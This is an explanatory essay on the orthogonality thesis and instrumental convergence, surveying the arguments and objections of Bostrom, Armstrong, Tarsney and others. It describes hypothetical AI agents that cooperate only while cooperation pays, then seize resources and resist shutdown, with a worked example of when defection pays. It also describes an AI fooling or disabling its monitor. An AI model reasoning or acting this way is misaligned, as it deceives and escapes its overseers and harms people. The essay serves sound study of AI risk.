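# The orthogonality of intelligence and values, and why unaligned agents might compete with humans for resources

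## How the argument runs, and the terms it uses

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. The name refers to orthogonal axes on a graph, which stand at right angles, so a position on one gives no information about the position on the other. The thesis is of interest mostly as the starting point of an argument that a very capable AI system with goals unlike ours might take the matter, energy and space that people depend on, without any wish to harm them.

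In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) describes a hypothetical AI system, far cleverer than any person, whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. The digits never run out, so the system never finishes, and more computers would always let it calculate more of them. Computers need metal, land and electricity, and people already use much of what is within easy reach. People also sometimes switch machines off, which would stop the calculation. So even this harmless-sounding goal gives the system a reason to gather as much material as it can and, Bostrom adds, to get rid of threats to itself if possible.

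All of this could stay hidden for a long time. If the easiest way to get electricity is to do useful work and pay the bill, the system will do useful work, and may be an excellent employee. But its good conduct depends on its circumstances. Once it expects more digits from a world without people than from continued cooperation, it stops cooperating. Its goal hasn't changed, and it hasn't come to dislike people, who only ever mattered to it as a help or a hindrance to getting digits.

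### The terms

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) roughly defines an agent as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model that answers a single question is barely an agent. It becomes more like one when a programmer puts it in a loop. A user gives an objective, the model writes a plan, other software carries out the plan, and the results go back to the model, which can then revise the plan.

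Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, whether those goals are good or bad. A forger who plans a fraud and a doctor who plans a vaccination campaign may be equally intelligent in this sense. Someone who objects that a truly intelligent person would not forge banknotes is using the word differently.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which people do because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of many other things they want. This is also a small example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals. You can predict that your neighbour will file a return without knowing whether they care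 most about opera or football. The most important instrumental goal in what follows is acquiring resources, meaning matter, energy, space, time, computing power and money, which an agent can use for many purposes.

Most of this literature uses expected utility to work out what an agent with a given goal would do. Each possible outcome is assigned a number for how good it is by the agent's own standards. An act's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the act. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

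An example with invented figures shows how this works for the pi agent, whose utility is the number of digits it computes, in trillions. If it stays on the computer its owners gave it, it gets 10 for certain. If it tries to seize a nearby data centre, it gets 30 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, because its owners then shut it down. With a 20% chance of success, the attempt has an expected utility of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 1 = 6.8, which is less than 10, so the agent stays where it is. With a 60% chance, the expected utility is 18.4, so it makes the attempt. It switches when the chance of success passes about 31%. Below that threshold, an observer who saw only the agent's behaviour could not tell it from an agent that respected property.

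Tarsney points out that expected utility theory describes how an agent chooses but leaves open what it wants, since any ranking of outcomes fits the formula. It is still a substantial assumption that agents choose this way. The usual defence is that an agent who breaks the theory's rules can lose resources and get nothing in return. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so travels in circles for ever without ending up better off. Such preferences put an agent at a disadvantage against competitors and under natural selection, so highly developed agents are supposed to have got rid of them. Tarsney is sceptical of that inference. Bostrom also allows that an agent can live comfortably with some incoherent beliefs if it never meets anybody in a position to exploit them.

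Common definitions of misalignment are broad. Many writers call a system misaligned if its goals or behaviour are unintended, or undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would then count. Nobody fears that system, so the argument about resources needs a stronger sense of "unaligned": an agent is unaligned if its final goals give human interests little or no weight, whether or not it is hostile. The pi agent gives them no weight, but the argument can also apply to an agent that gives them a little, in a case that Thorstad calls rapid swamping. Suppose an agent cares somewhat about people but also cares about digits, and has so many digits within its reach that their value to the agent outweighs the loss of human control over the world. This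 agent would make the same choice as one that cared only about digits.

Finally, a superintelligence is an agent far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it similarly and counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community achieve things that no individual could, but they do not qualify either, because they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect and are much worse than a single person at some tasks, such as holding a conversation. *The Problem* (2024), an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to act to prevent an AI catastrophe,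 gives a similar definition and explicitly adds economic and military ability.

Superintelligence matters to the argument mainly because it makes an agent more likely to succeed in seizing resources. In the data-centre example, greater capability would raise the chance of a successful seizure from 20% to 60%. A weak agent with the same goal would have the same reason to want the data centre, but would leave it alone because its chance of success would be too low.

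### The five steps

Getting from a strange goal to a conflict with people takes five claims.

1. A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, including one as pointless as the digits of pi.
2. The agents that people actually build may well have final goals that leave humans out.
3. More resources help with almost any final goal.
4. Such an agent would actually pursue resources, and on a large scale.
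5. It would do so at human expense, when it might instead have traded with people, left them a share or gone elsewhere.

The orthogonality thesis supplies only step 1. It is a claim about which minds are possible, so one can accept it without expecting a given kind of mind to be built. Bostrom notes that it also leaves open how easy it would be in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

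Step 2, that the agents we build may well leave humans out, depends on a further premise that Tarsney calls alignment difficulty: it is hard to give an agent the values you intend, or at least hard to be confident that you have done so before you deploy it. Tarsney defends part of the wider argument but is undecided about this premise. Some of its supporters start from the range of possible goals. A version of MIRI's essay *The problem* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, includes the claim that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. That may well be true, but developers do not choose goals at random, so how much it matters depends on how closely training can steer a system towards the few goals that people would like.

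Steps 3, 4 and 5 are easy to confuse, partly because of how instrumental convergence is usually defined. Bostrom writes that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents. Thorstad objects to the word "implying" because agents have several goals at once, and one goal can rule out something that would help with another. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

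Pursuing something is also different from pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Most people want a salary, far fewer would seriously harm others for money, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. The fear of catastrophe is justified only if unaligned agents would go that far, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments establish much less.

The bank example works because Thorstad already cares about other people. The pi agent doesn't, so it lacks the scruples that keep Thorstad from stealing from the bank, and only the risk of failure deters it. Step 4, the claim that an agent would really pursue resources on a large scale, therefore depends heavily on step 2. If the agents we build object even moderately strongly to harming people, we can infer little about what they will do from the usefulness of resources.

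Other writers divide the argument differently. Joe Carlsmith, whose version Thorstad examines, uses six premises about the period up to 2070: developers will be able to build powerful AI agents; they will have strong incentives to do so; aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people; their power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all power; and that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or its long-term prospects. Orthogonality is not a separate premise. MIRI starts even earlier, with the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. The five steps assume that somebody builds a highly capable agent and describe what would follow.

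Long arguments of this kind become less certain with each step. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 33%, which is still worrying when the outcome is the loss of everything people need. A critic only has to refute one step, and strong evidence for one step does not support the others.

### Where the argument came from

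The idea was circulating on mailing lists by the late 1990s. In March 1999 Bostrom suggested that if a rapidly self-improving AI were better off with our atoms than without them, "however slightly", everyone could die unless its makers had taken care to make it ethical. Brown (1999), replying on the list, did not believe such a being would bother. A mind running a trillion times faster than ours would find moving matter in bulk agonisingly slow, and would probably leave for somewhere with more interesting physics, such as the surface of a neutron star. (At that speed one second would feel like more than 30,000 years.) This is an early objection to step 5, the claim that people would be the losers. But Bostrom's "however slightly" already allows for the atoms being worth very little, and a mind that has somewhere better to be can still leave machines behind to collect them if doing so takes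 almost no effort.

The argument's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, comes from the 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Well-meaning programmers give the system this goal by mistake, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom also used the independence of intelligence and motive to argue, more hopefully, that a superintelligence could just as well have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no urge to rebel. He ends the paper by recommending that people build superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect us from other dangers.

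Two works published in 2008 shifted attention from the strange goals an AI might have to the ordinary means it would use to pursue them. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in a conference volume in February 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". In the accompanying talk, Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot, which would resist being switched off and try to steal resources because it could not play chess without power. In a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI able to rearrange matter throughout the solar system. In the line now quoted most often, the AI neither hates nor loves people, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

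Bostrom's 2012 paper combined orthogonality with instrumental convergence. Orthogonality means that a superintelligence's final goal could be almost anything. Instrumental convergence makes some of its behaviour predictable anyway, because it will probably have a use for resources whatever its final goal is. Yudkowsky later listed the two claims separately when he asked the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic about the danger, which of them he denied. Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Yudkowsky's next claim was that if an AI that makes paperclips leaves you alive, it gives up the paperclips it could have made from you.

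For most of this history, nobody could usefully apply the argument to an existing AI system. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, without anyone approving each step. Whether an agent will take resources it wasn't given has therefore become a practical question.

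## What the orthogonality thesis claims, and the case for it

Bostrom's 2012 version of the thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in theory have "more or less any final goal". The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions, and Bostrom mentions three. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complex goal, because the goal takes up memory. A goal also has to guide an agent's decisions to count as the agent's goal, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. For example, storing a treatise on justice on a computer doesn't make the computer want justice. Finally, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

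Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that the thesis is false if taken literally and defends a narrower version. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes hopelessly unwieldy goals, since an agent that needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is will accomplish little. He keeps unachievable goals because an agent can still pursue them. For example, an agent can try to disprove a basic rule of logic, and mathematicians have occasionally attempted something similar.

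These exceptions do little to reduce the concern about an intelligent agent whose goal is to make paperclips, since that goal is short and does not mention intelligence. The memory exception also matters less for larger minds, which have room for more complicated goals.

### Possible, easy or likely

People use "orthogonality" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a highly intelligent agent with a given goal is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference website that Yudkowsky helped to write, states that at least one such agent exists among all possible designs. Particular designs may still be unable to have particular goals.

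The possibility claim contradicts the view that every AI must end up with the same values, whether kindness to all living things or interest only in its own survival. It allows for both a kind superintelligence and an indifferent one, so if developers try to build a kind AI and fail, they can't count on it to notice the mistake and become kind by itself. The claim doesn't establish how likely any of these outcomes is.

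Strong orthogonality, Yudkowsky's version, adds that a strange goal need not make an agent harder to build or less capable, except where the goal itself is hard to achieve. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would still stop to eat so that we could keep working. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so according to strong orthogonality it could be at least as good at answering them. The exception covers goals such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, which we couldn't do for any payment.

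If strong orthogonality is true, we shouldn't expect a silly goal to make a paperclip maximiser lose to a kinder rival. The claim would be false if, for example, such an agent could keep its goal only by having a blind spot about how pointless paperclips are, and that blind spot made it worse at everything else. We can't infer from strong orthogonality how often people will build paperclip maximisers. Jessica Taylor doubts that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally natural, and her objection depends on what happens to goals as a mind learns.

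In the comments on the Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that 99% confidence in the claim was far too high. Yudkowsky asked whether a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as efficient a thinker as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano answered that 99% confidence would be too high even if the maximiser only had to be 50% as efficient, though this weaker claim was at least "very likely". His doubts did not come from optimism, since he thought that if some goals were a handicap, human values were much more likely to be among them than paperclips. One reason might be that a training process can check goals about an agent's own sensory data more easily than goals about the outside world.

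Many readers take the word "orthogonality" to mean a third claim, that knowing how intelligent an agent is doesn't help you predict its goals. Neither Bostrom's wording nor Yudkowsky's implies this. Every combination of height and income is possible, for instance, but knowing somebody's height might still help you guess their income.

Even this independence claim would not show that a superintelligence is likely to be dangerous. Suppose that 90% of weak AI systems and 90% of strong ones have goals that are good for people. Goals are then independent of intelligence, but a superintelligence still has a 90% chance of having good ones. To conclude that it is likely to be dangerous, you also need step 2, the claim that the agents people build may well have goals that leave humans out.

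### Why the combination seems possible

The simplest argument is that there are a vast number of possible minds. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem about as different as two people can be but had nearly identical brains. Human minds are a small cluster in the much larger space of possible minds. Arbital argues that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that no mind has some property has that many chances to be wrong.

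The argument from the size of the space of possible minds proves too much, because it would equally support the existence of brilliant minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. Anton Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, compares it to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are infinitely many whole numbers, though none does. Yudkowsky replied that the size of the space was meant only to weaken the intuition that an AI must want some particular thing, and that other arguments are needed to support the thesis itself.

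The better argument is that a strange goal doesn't impair an agent's predictions the way a false belief does. An agent that gets its sums wrong will build bridges that fall down, but one that prefers paperclips to people can predict how bridges behave as well as we can and use them to transport wire for making paperclips. A toy planner shows how this could work.

Suppose a planning program runs a workshop with one worn machine and two working days left. Each day, it can make paperclips, make syringes or service the machine. The worn machine makes 100 paperclips or 40 syringes a day, and servicing it triples its output. The program lists all nine two-day plans, predicts what each would produce, scores each plan and carries out the one with the highest score.

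If the score is the number of paperclips, the program services the machine on the first day and makes 300 paperclips on the second, more than the 200 it would make by starting straight away. If one line of code is changed so that the score is the number of syringes, the program services the machine and makes 120 syringes, instead of the 80 it would make by starting straight away. If the score is minus the total number of objects produced, the program services the machine twice and makes nothing. The program considers the same plans, makes the same predictions and does the same amount of computation in each case.

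The program also doesn't need to like maintenance to discover that servicing the machine is useful. Arbital makes this point about curiosity. A paperclip maximiser that is interested only in paperclips need not fall behind in science, because if research would eventually lead to more paperclips, a competent planner can work that out and do the research.

### Armstrong's argument

The example of nine plans for a workshop is much too simple to settle the question for superintelligence. Armstrong tries to extend the case in stages, starting with ideal agents that nobody could build and ending with agents that people might build.

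The main ideal agent is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a number called a reward. AIXI is not told what kind of world it is in, so it begins with every computer program that could be producing its observations. It favours simple explanations by halving a program's weight for every extra bit of length, and it discards programs whose predictions turn out wrong. It then chooses the course of action with the highest total future reward, taking a weighted average over the remaining programs.

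Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI in effect gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Pulling lever A would bring a reward of 5 if the shorter program is right and nothing if the longer one is. Pulling lever B would bring 3 if the shorter program is right and 10 if the longer one is. The expected reward is 0.8 × 5 = 4 for lever A and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 for lever B, so AIXI pulls B.

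AIXI picks the policy π that maximises the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν) over all possible worlds ν. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that produces the world, and V(π, ν) is the total reward the policy is expected to collect there. Only V depends on the goal. Armstrong argues that any goal whose achievement you can measure can supply the rewards, and AIXI will then pursue it at least as well as any other agent could, apart from a fixed allowance for reward lost while learning.

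No computer can run AIXI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes it as more a theory or definition than an algorithm, because a computer could only approach its choices through an endless series of approximations. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the paper that Armstrong cites, identifies this incomputability as AIXI's major drawback.

AIXI's goal is also a problem. AIXI is designed to maximize its reward signal, and Arbital concedes that it would not be easy to adapt the design to pursue something in the outside world, such as diamonds. An AIXI that gets a reward for each diamond has a reason to take control of whatever sends the rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) partly fixes this by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions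 and observations. The paper proves that a best policy exists as long as the function is continuous, which roughly means that the distant future can't make a sudden difference to the score.

Without continuity there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t, so pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Pressing one step later always earns more, but an agent that waits for ever earns nothing. This is a real exception to "any goal", but a minor one, because an agent that presses at step 1,000 earns almost as much as possible. The larger gap remains, because a goal defined over observations of diamonds is not the same as a goal about diamonds themselves.

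Armstrong next asks whether an efficient agent with any given goal could exist in our universe, with its limited computing power. He imagines an AIXI-like agent with unlimited resources and some goal G that tries to design a machine to pursue G in our world. If it succeeds, such a machine is possible, even though the designer is not. Someone who denies the thesis for G must therefore hold that the designer would fail. They must also hold that a human society would fail, even with a million years, vast resources and a powerful being threatening to destroy everyone unless it produced the design, and that no training process or course of evolution could produce such an agent. Armstrong argues that they must even deny that a rich and determined society could achieve G by its own efforts, because an organised society is itself a kind of agent.

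These commitments sound absurd, but they make a weaker argument than the length of the list suggests. Armstrong acknowledges that they all follow from the first, that no efficient agent with goal G can exist, so they illustrate what denying the thesis means without adding separate evidence against the denial. Also, a society that makes paperclips under threat has survival as its final goal, so someone could accept that it would make plenty of paperclips and still doubt that anything intelligent could want them for their own sake.

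Armstrong's next stage partly answers that doubt. It considers AI of roughly human ability and assumes that people can build it. The thesis is trivially true of an AI with an explicit goal written into its code, like the workshop planner. For other designs, Armstrong starts with the goals that people already have, which range from those of saints to those of serial killers. We could presumably build an AI with any goal that a person has ever had, if only by copying that person's brain into a computer.

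Armstrong suggests extending the argument beyond human goals by building a threat into the machine. Someone with a gun to their head will devote all their ingenuity to almost any task, and the threat does not make them less intelligent. Similarly, a program with human-level ability and survival as its overriding goal could be combined with a second, simple program that counts paperclips and erases the first if there are too few. Together they form a capable agent that makes paperclips. Other methods include introducing random errors and then improving the result, and building an agent whose only aim is to frustrate somebody else's plans.

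The gun gives the captive a reason to fool or disable the monitor, and a cleverer captive is more likely to succeed. Armstrong faces the same problem with a committee of human-level AIs that supervises a superintelligence, and accepts that this arrangement fails if the superintelligence is good enough at tricking any committee.

For superhuman AI, Armstrong relies more on oracles, systems that accurately answer questions about the world. If a human-level AI with goal G were connected to an oracle, it could ask what would happen if it took each of its options, then pick the one that best serves G. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that this could work has to say that nobody can build an oracle, or that an oracle would stop answering accurately when somebody used it for the wrong purpose.

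This is the most persuasive part of the paper, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and it is hard to see why that ability should work for only a few goals. Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build, however. The arguments are stronger against convergence, the idea that every superintelligence we might design would end up with one of a few goals, than against the idea that we could not build agents with some large categories of goals. For example, if the only workable route to superintelligence is to copy human brains and improve them, paperclip maximisers could be possible even though no one could make one.

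### When there is no separate goal to replace

The workshop planner and AIXI both keep the goal separate from the rest of the system. *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay on how this picture fits machine learning, points out that many trained systems do not. A full planner has a model of the world, a search procedure and a reward function, and you can replace any of them without changing the others. But planning from scratch at every step takes an enormous amount of computation, so developers often avoid most of it by training a network to go straight from a situation to an action.

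Suppose a network learned to run the workshop by trial and error, with paperclips as the reward. It would learn to service the machine and then make paperclips. If the owner later wanted syringes, there would be no line of code to change, because the network's knowledge and goal would be mixed in the same weights. The network might not even have learned how many syringes the machine can make, since that never affected its reward. The owner would have to train it again.

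However, the owner could retrain it. The essay distinguishes building a system for any goal from changing a system's goal while it runs, and its argument covers only the second. Bostrom's thesis requires only that the first be possible. Strong orthogonality is easier to challenge, because the difficulty of training may depend on the goal. It is easy to reward a network for making paperclips, because a camera can count them, and much harder to reward it for justice.

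Language models have regained some of the planner's flexibility, since the same network will plan a wedding or an advertising campaign depending on what the user asks for. One commenter on the essay suggests that these models can pursue any goal a person might plausibly have, because they learned from text written by people. That range is very wide, but much narrower than "more or less any final goal".

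### Is the thesis trivial?

Many critics accept that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but object to how people use this fact in arguments. Geraschenko wrote in 2016 that the thesis seemed "true-but-useless" when its supporters defended it and "useful-but-implausible" when they used it, and that they might not notice the switch.

Cooper's essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* develops the complaint in detail. It describes a motte and bailey, in which people advance a strong claim but retreat to a more defensible one when challenged. The defensible claim is that intelligence can go with almost any motive. Cooper identifies two stronger claims. The first is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, which Cooper finds plausible but in need of its own evidence. The second is that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated, so that a friendly AI would be an extraordinary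 fluke.

Cooper has some evidence that people confuse these claims. In a poll of people in effective altruism, a movement that has worked a lot on AI safety, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are at most extremely weakly related. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and some respondents to the first poll may have understood "no relationship" as "no logical connection".

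Cooper also blames the original papers. Armstrong writes that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He probably meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but readers can easily take the phrase to mean that all goals are about equally likely. Yet intelligence and good motives could go together in practice. Nearly all developers want an AI that is good for people, and if that is not much harder to build than any other kind, most powerful systems may turn out that way.

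According to *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose considers the thesis trivial, false or meaningless, depending on how one reads it. The post replies that the thesis is not trivial, because it changed Yudkowsky's mind. As a young man who hoped to build superintelligence, Yudkowsky argued that it would help with almost any ultimate purpose, so people should build it even before they knew the meaning of life. Replacing the meaning of life with paperclips exposes the flaw in this argument. Commenters on the post accepted the history but pointed out that the thesis is compatible with any probability of disaster from 0 to 1.

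Supporters mostly agree that the thesis should sound obvious. In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say the thesis is meant to answer people who feel that a really smart machine would find paperclips boring and choose something better to do. Like Bostrom, they add that it is not a claim about how easy it is to give an AI one goal or another. In 2013, Armstrong found the opposing view surprisingly common and cited academics who expected any sufficiently rational agent to respect the freedom and well-being of others.

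This reply successfully defends Bostrom's thesis, but it doesn't answer Cooper's complaint. In one sentence of the 2012 paper, Bostrom moves from what is possible to what is likely, arguing that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. As Cooper notes, this is a claim about which goals are more likely. It needs its own support, and it looks much less certain than it did in 2012 because language models easily pick up human concerns from human writing.

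Some critics make the opposite mistake and attack a claim the thesis does not make. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, whereas evolved creatures learn what they need to survive and flourish. That may be a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a paperclip maximiser, but it does not show that one is impossible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, is more careful. It accepts that such an agent is possible and disputes only whether realistic training and competition would produce one.

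Tarsney draws a practical conclusion from the weak claim alone. Suppose a company has trained a very capable system. Its capability doesn't guarantee that it cares about human welfare or has any aversion to power. If agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, the company should not be extremely confident before deployment that this system won't. To become confident, it needs evidence about the system's goals, which a high score on an intelligence test doesn't provide.

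## Whether intelligence brings moral goals with it

If high intelligence led to good goals by itself, a company would have less need to check its AI system's goals. Many people seem to assume that it does. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) describes an unspoken assumption that better-performing AI will also be more moral. Philosophers have a more careful version with three premises, in which a mind clever enough to outwit humanity would also see that it shouldn't turn humanity into paperclips.

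1. There are moral facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would learn them.
3. Any agent that grasps them is moved to act on them.

If all three are true, and the motivation is strong enough to override its other motives, a superintelligence would act morally whatever goal its makers gave it, and the orthogonality thesis would be false. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because it requires so much at once. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he doubts that it holds but takes the possibility seriously.

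Many philosophers accept parts of the argument. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the first premise, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards a view like the third. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that people who believe in moral facts are less likely than others to accept the third premise, so the share who hold both is probably lower.

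### Moral facts and how an AI might learn them

The first premise is moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks about them. According to a realist, torturing people for fun is wrong in much the same way that seventeen is prime, so a society in which everyone approved of it would be mistaken. An anti-realist may condemn torture just as firmly, but denies that its wrongness is a fact independent of what people think. If anti-realists are right, a superintelligence that learned everything about what people value would have no further moral truth to discover.

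Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, argues for the second premise in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023). An AI able to take over the world would surely know calculus and that there are no married bachelors. Nobody discovers such truths by examining physical objects, so if the AI can work them out, it should be able to work out moral truths too.

The comparison with mathematics is weak because moral errors can be harder to detect. An engineer who gets the calculus wrong finds out when the bridge sags, but an agent that falsely believes paperclips matter most gets no such correction, because the belief doesn't make its factories run any worse. Careful thought might still reveal the truth, though people have thought hard about ethics for more than two thousand years and still disagree about the basics. Even if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, *Against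 Coercion* (2026) allows only "a decent chance" that humans and AI would agree, because nobody knows exactly how either would discover them.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept a close connection between intelligence and moral reasoning, because the thesis is about final goals. Dung grants that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and give the most accurate answers about what it ought to do. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether an agent that knew what was right would care about doing it.

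### Whether moral beliefs motivate

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Believing that a pan is hot makes you reach for a cloth only because you would rather not burn your hand. Someone with the same belief who wanted a burn would grab the bare handle. On Hume's view, believing that an act is wrong also deters only those who want to avoid doing wrong. If he is right, a paperclip maximiser could know every moral fact and still keep making paperclips.

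The opposing view is moral internalism, the claim that sincerely judging that you ought to do something motivates you by itself, without a separate desire. It has some appeal. If a friend tells you that eating meat is deeply wrong and then orders a steak without hesitation, you may wonder whether they meant it.

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if, contrary to Hume, beliefs alone can motivate, and he describes three ways this might happen. An agent could have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, as a person might feel guilty about eating meat and order the steak anyway. Or an agent could be very intelligent without forming the kind of belief that motivates. It could, for example, predict exactly how people will react to cruelty without believing that cruelty is wrong. Or someone might build a mind that steers the world towards a goal even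 though nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

The possibility of overriding desires is the most convincing of the three, because many internalists already accept that other motives can outweigh moral motivation. The possibility of an alien mind is harder to assess, and it seems to fit systems that learn from human writing less naturally than it fits the systems people imagined in 2012.

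Dung goes further and argues that even the strictest internalism offers no protection. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice and never feel any pull to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, and is perhaps using the word "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Denying that it had made a genuine moral judgement would not change how it behaves.

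A realist could answer that a superintelligence would make genuine moral judgements, since it would surely understand what ordinary people understand. But if genuine judgement includes caring, the realist has added a motive to the definition of understanding, and must explain why skill at prediction and planning would produce that motive. Weaker kinds of internalism help even less, because they guarantee motivation only in people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. It isn't clear what "psychologically normal" would mean for a machine, and Lu (2026) warns in *Meta-ethics and AI* that theories designed around human morality may need substantial revision before they apply to AI.

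### Irrational but intelligent

Another common response is that devoting the universe to paperclips would be irrational, so a superintelligence wouldn't do it. Bostrom answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any that fall on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he feels pain and minds it as much as anyone. But on other days he would always choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday.

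Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Suppose this man needs an operation, and the hospital can do it on Tuesday without anaesthetic or on Wednesday with one. He chooses Tuesday, knowing exactly how much it will hurt. He may be perfectly efficient at comparing surgeons' records, negotiating the bill and booking a taxi. Parfit considers his preference irrational, and most people would probably agree. But his predictions and planning are sound, so he can be arbitrarily intelligent in the sense that matters for the orthogonality thesis.

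Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational. Even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand and obey, a superintelligence might lack some faculty needed to appreciate them. It would then fall short of full rationality but could still be very good at getting what it wants.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* draws the opposite lesson from Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. It argues that a fully rational man would recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and that a mind millions of times cleverer than any human would likewise recognise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. But Parfit's man can already know that Tuesday is a day like any other. Extra intelligence might help him act on his preferences more efficiently, though it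 is hard to say what further fact would change them.

The essay must therefore also claim that agents who reason well in general come to want the right things. It says it would be odd for a mind to reason well about everything except what is worth doing. That is a fair point if working out what is worth doing is a kind of reasoning like any other, but followers of Hume deny that it is.

### Whether learning makes agents better

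In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, accepts that a superintelligence could care about nothing but paperclips. But he thinks somebody would normally have to make an effort to separate its intelligence so far from its goals. At most, he believes in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

Aaronson's main evidence is education. It has made people better at achieving their goals, but he thinks it has also improved the goals, by widening people's sympathies and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He argues that anyone who sees knowledge as a means of moral improvement can't also believe that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. He also finds it strange that an AI would master moral philosophy in order to deceive us but never use it to question its goal of making paperclips.

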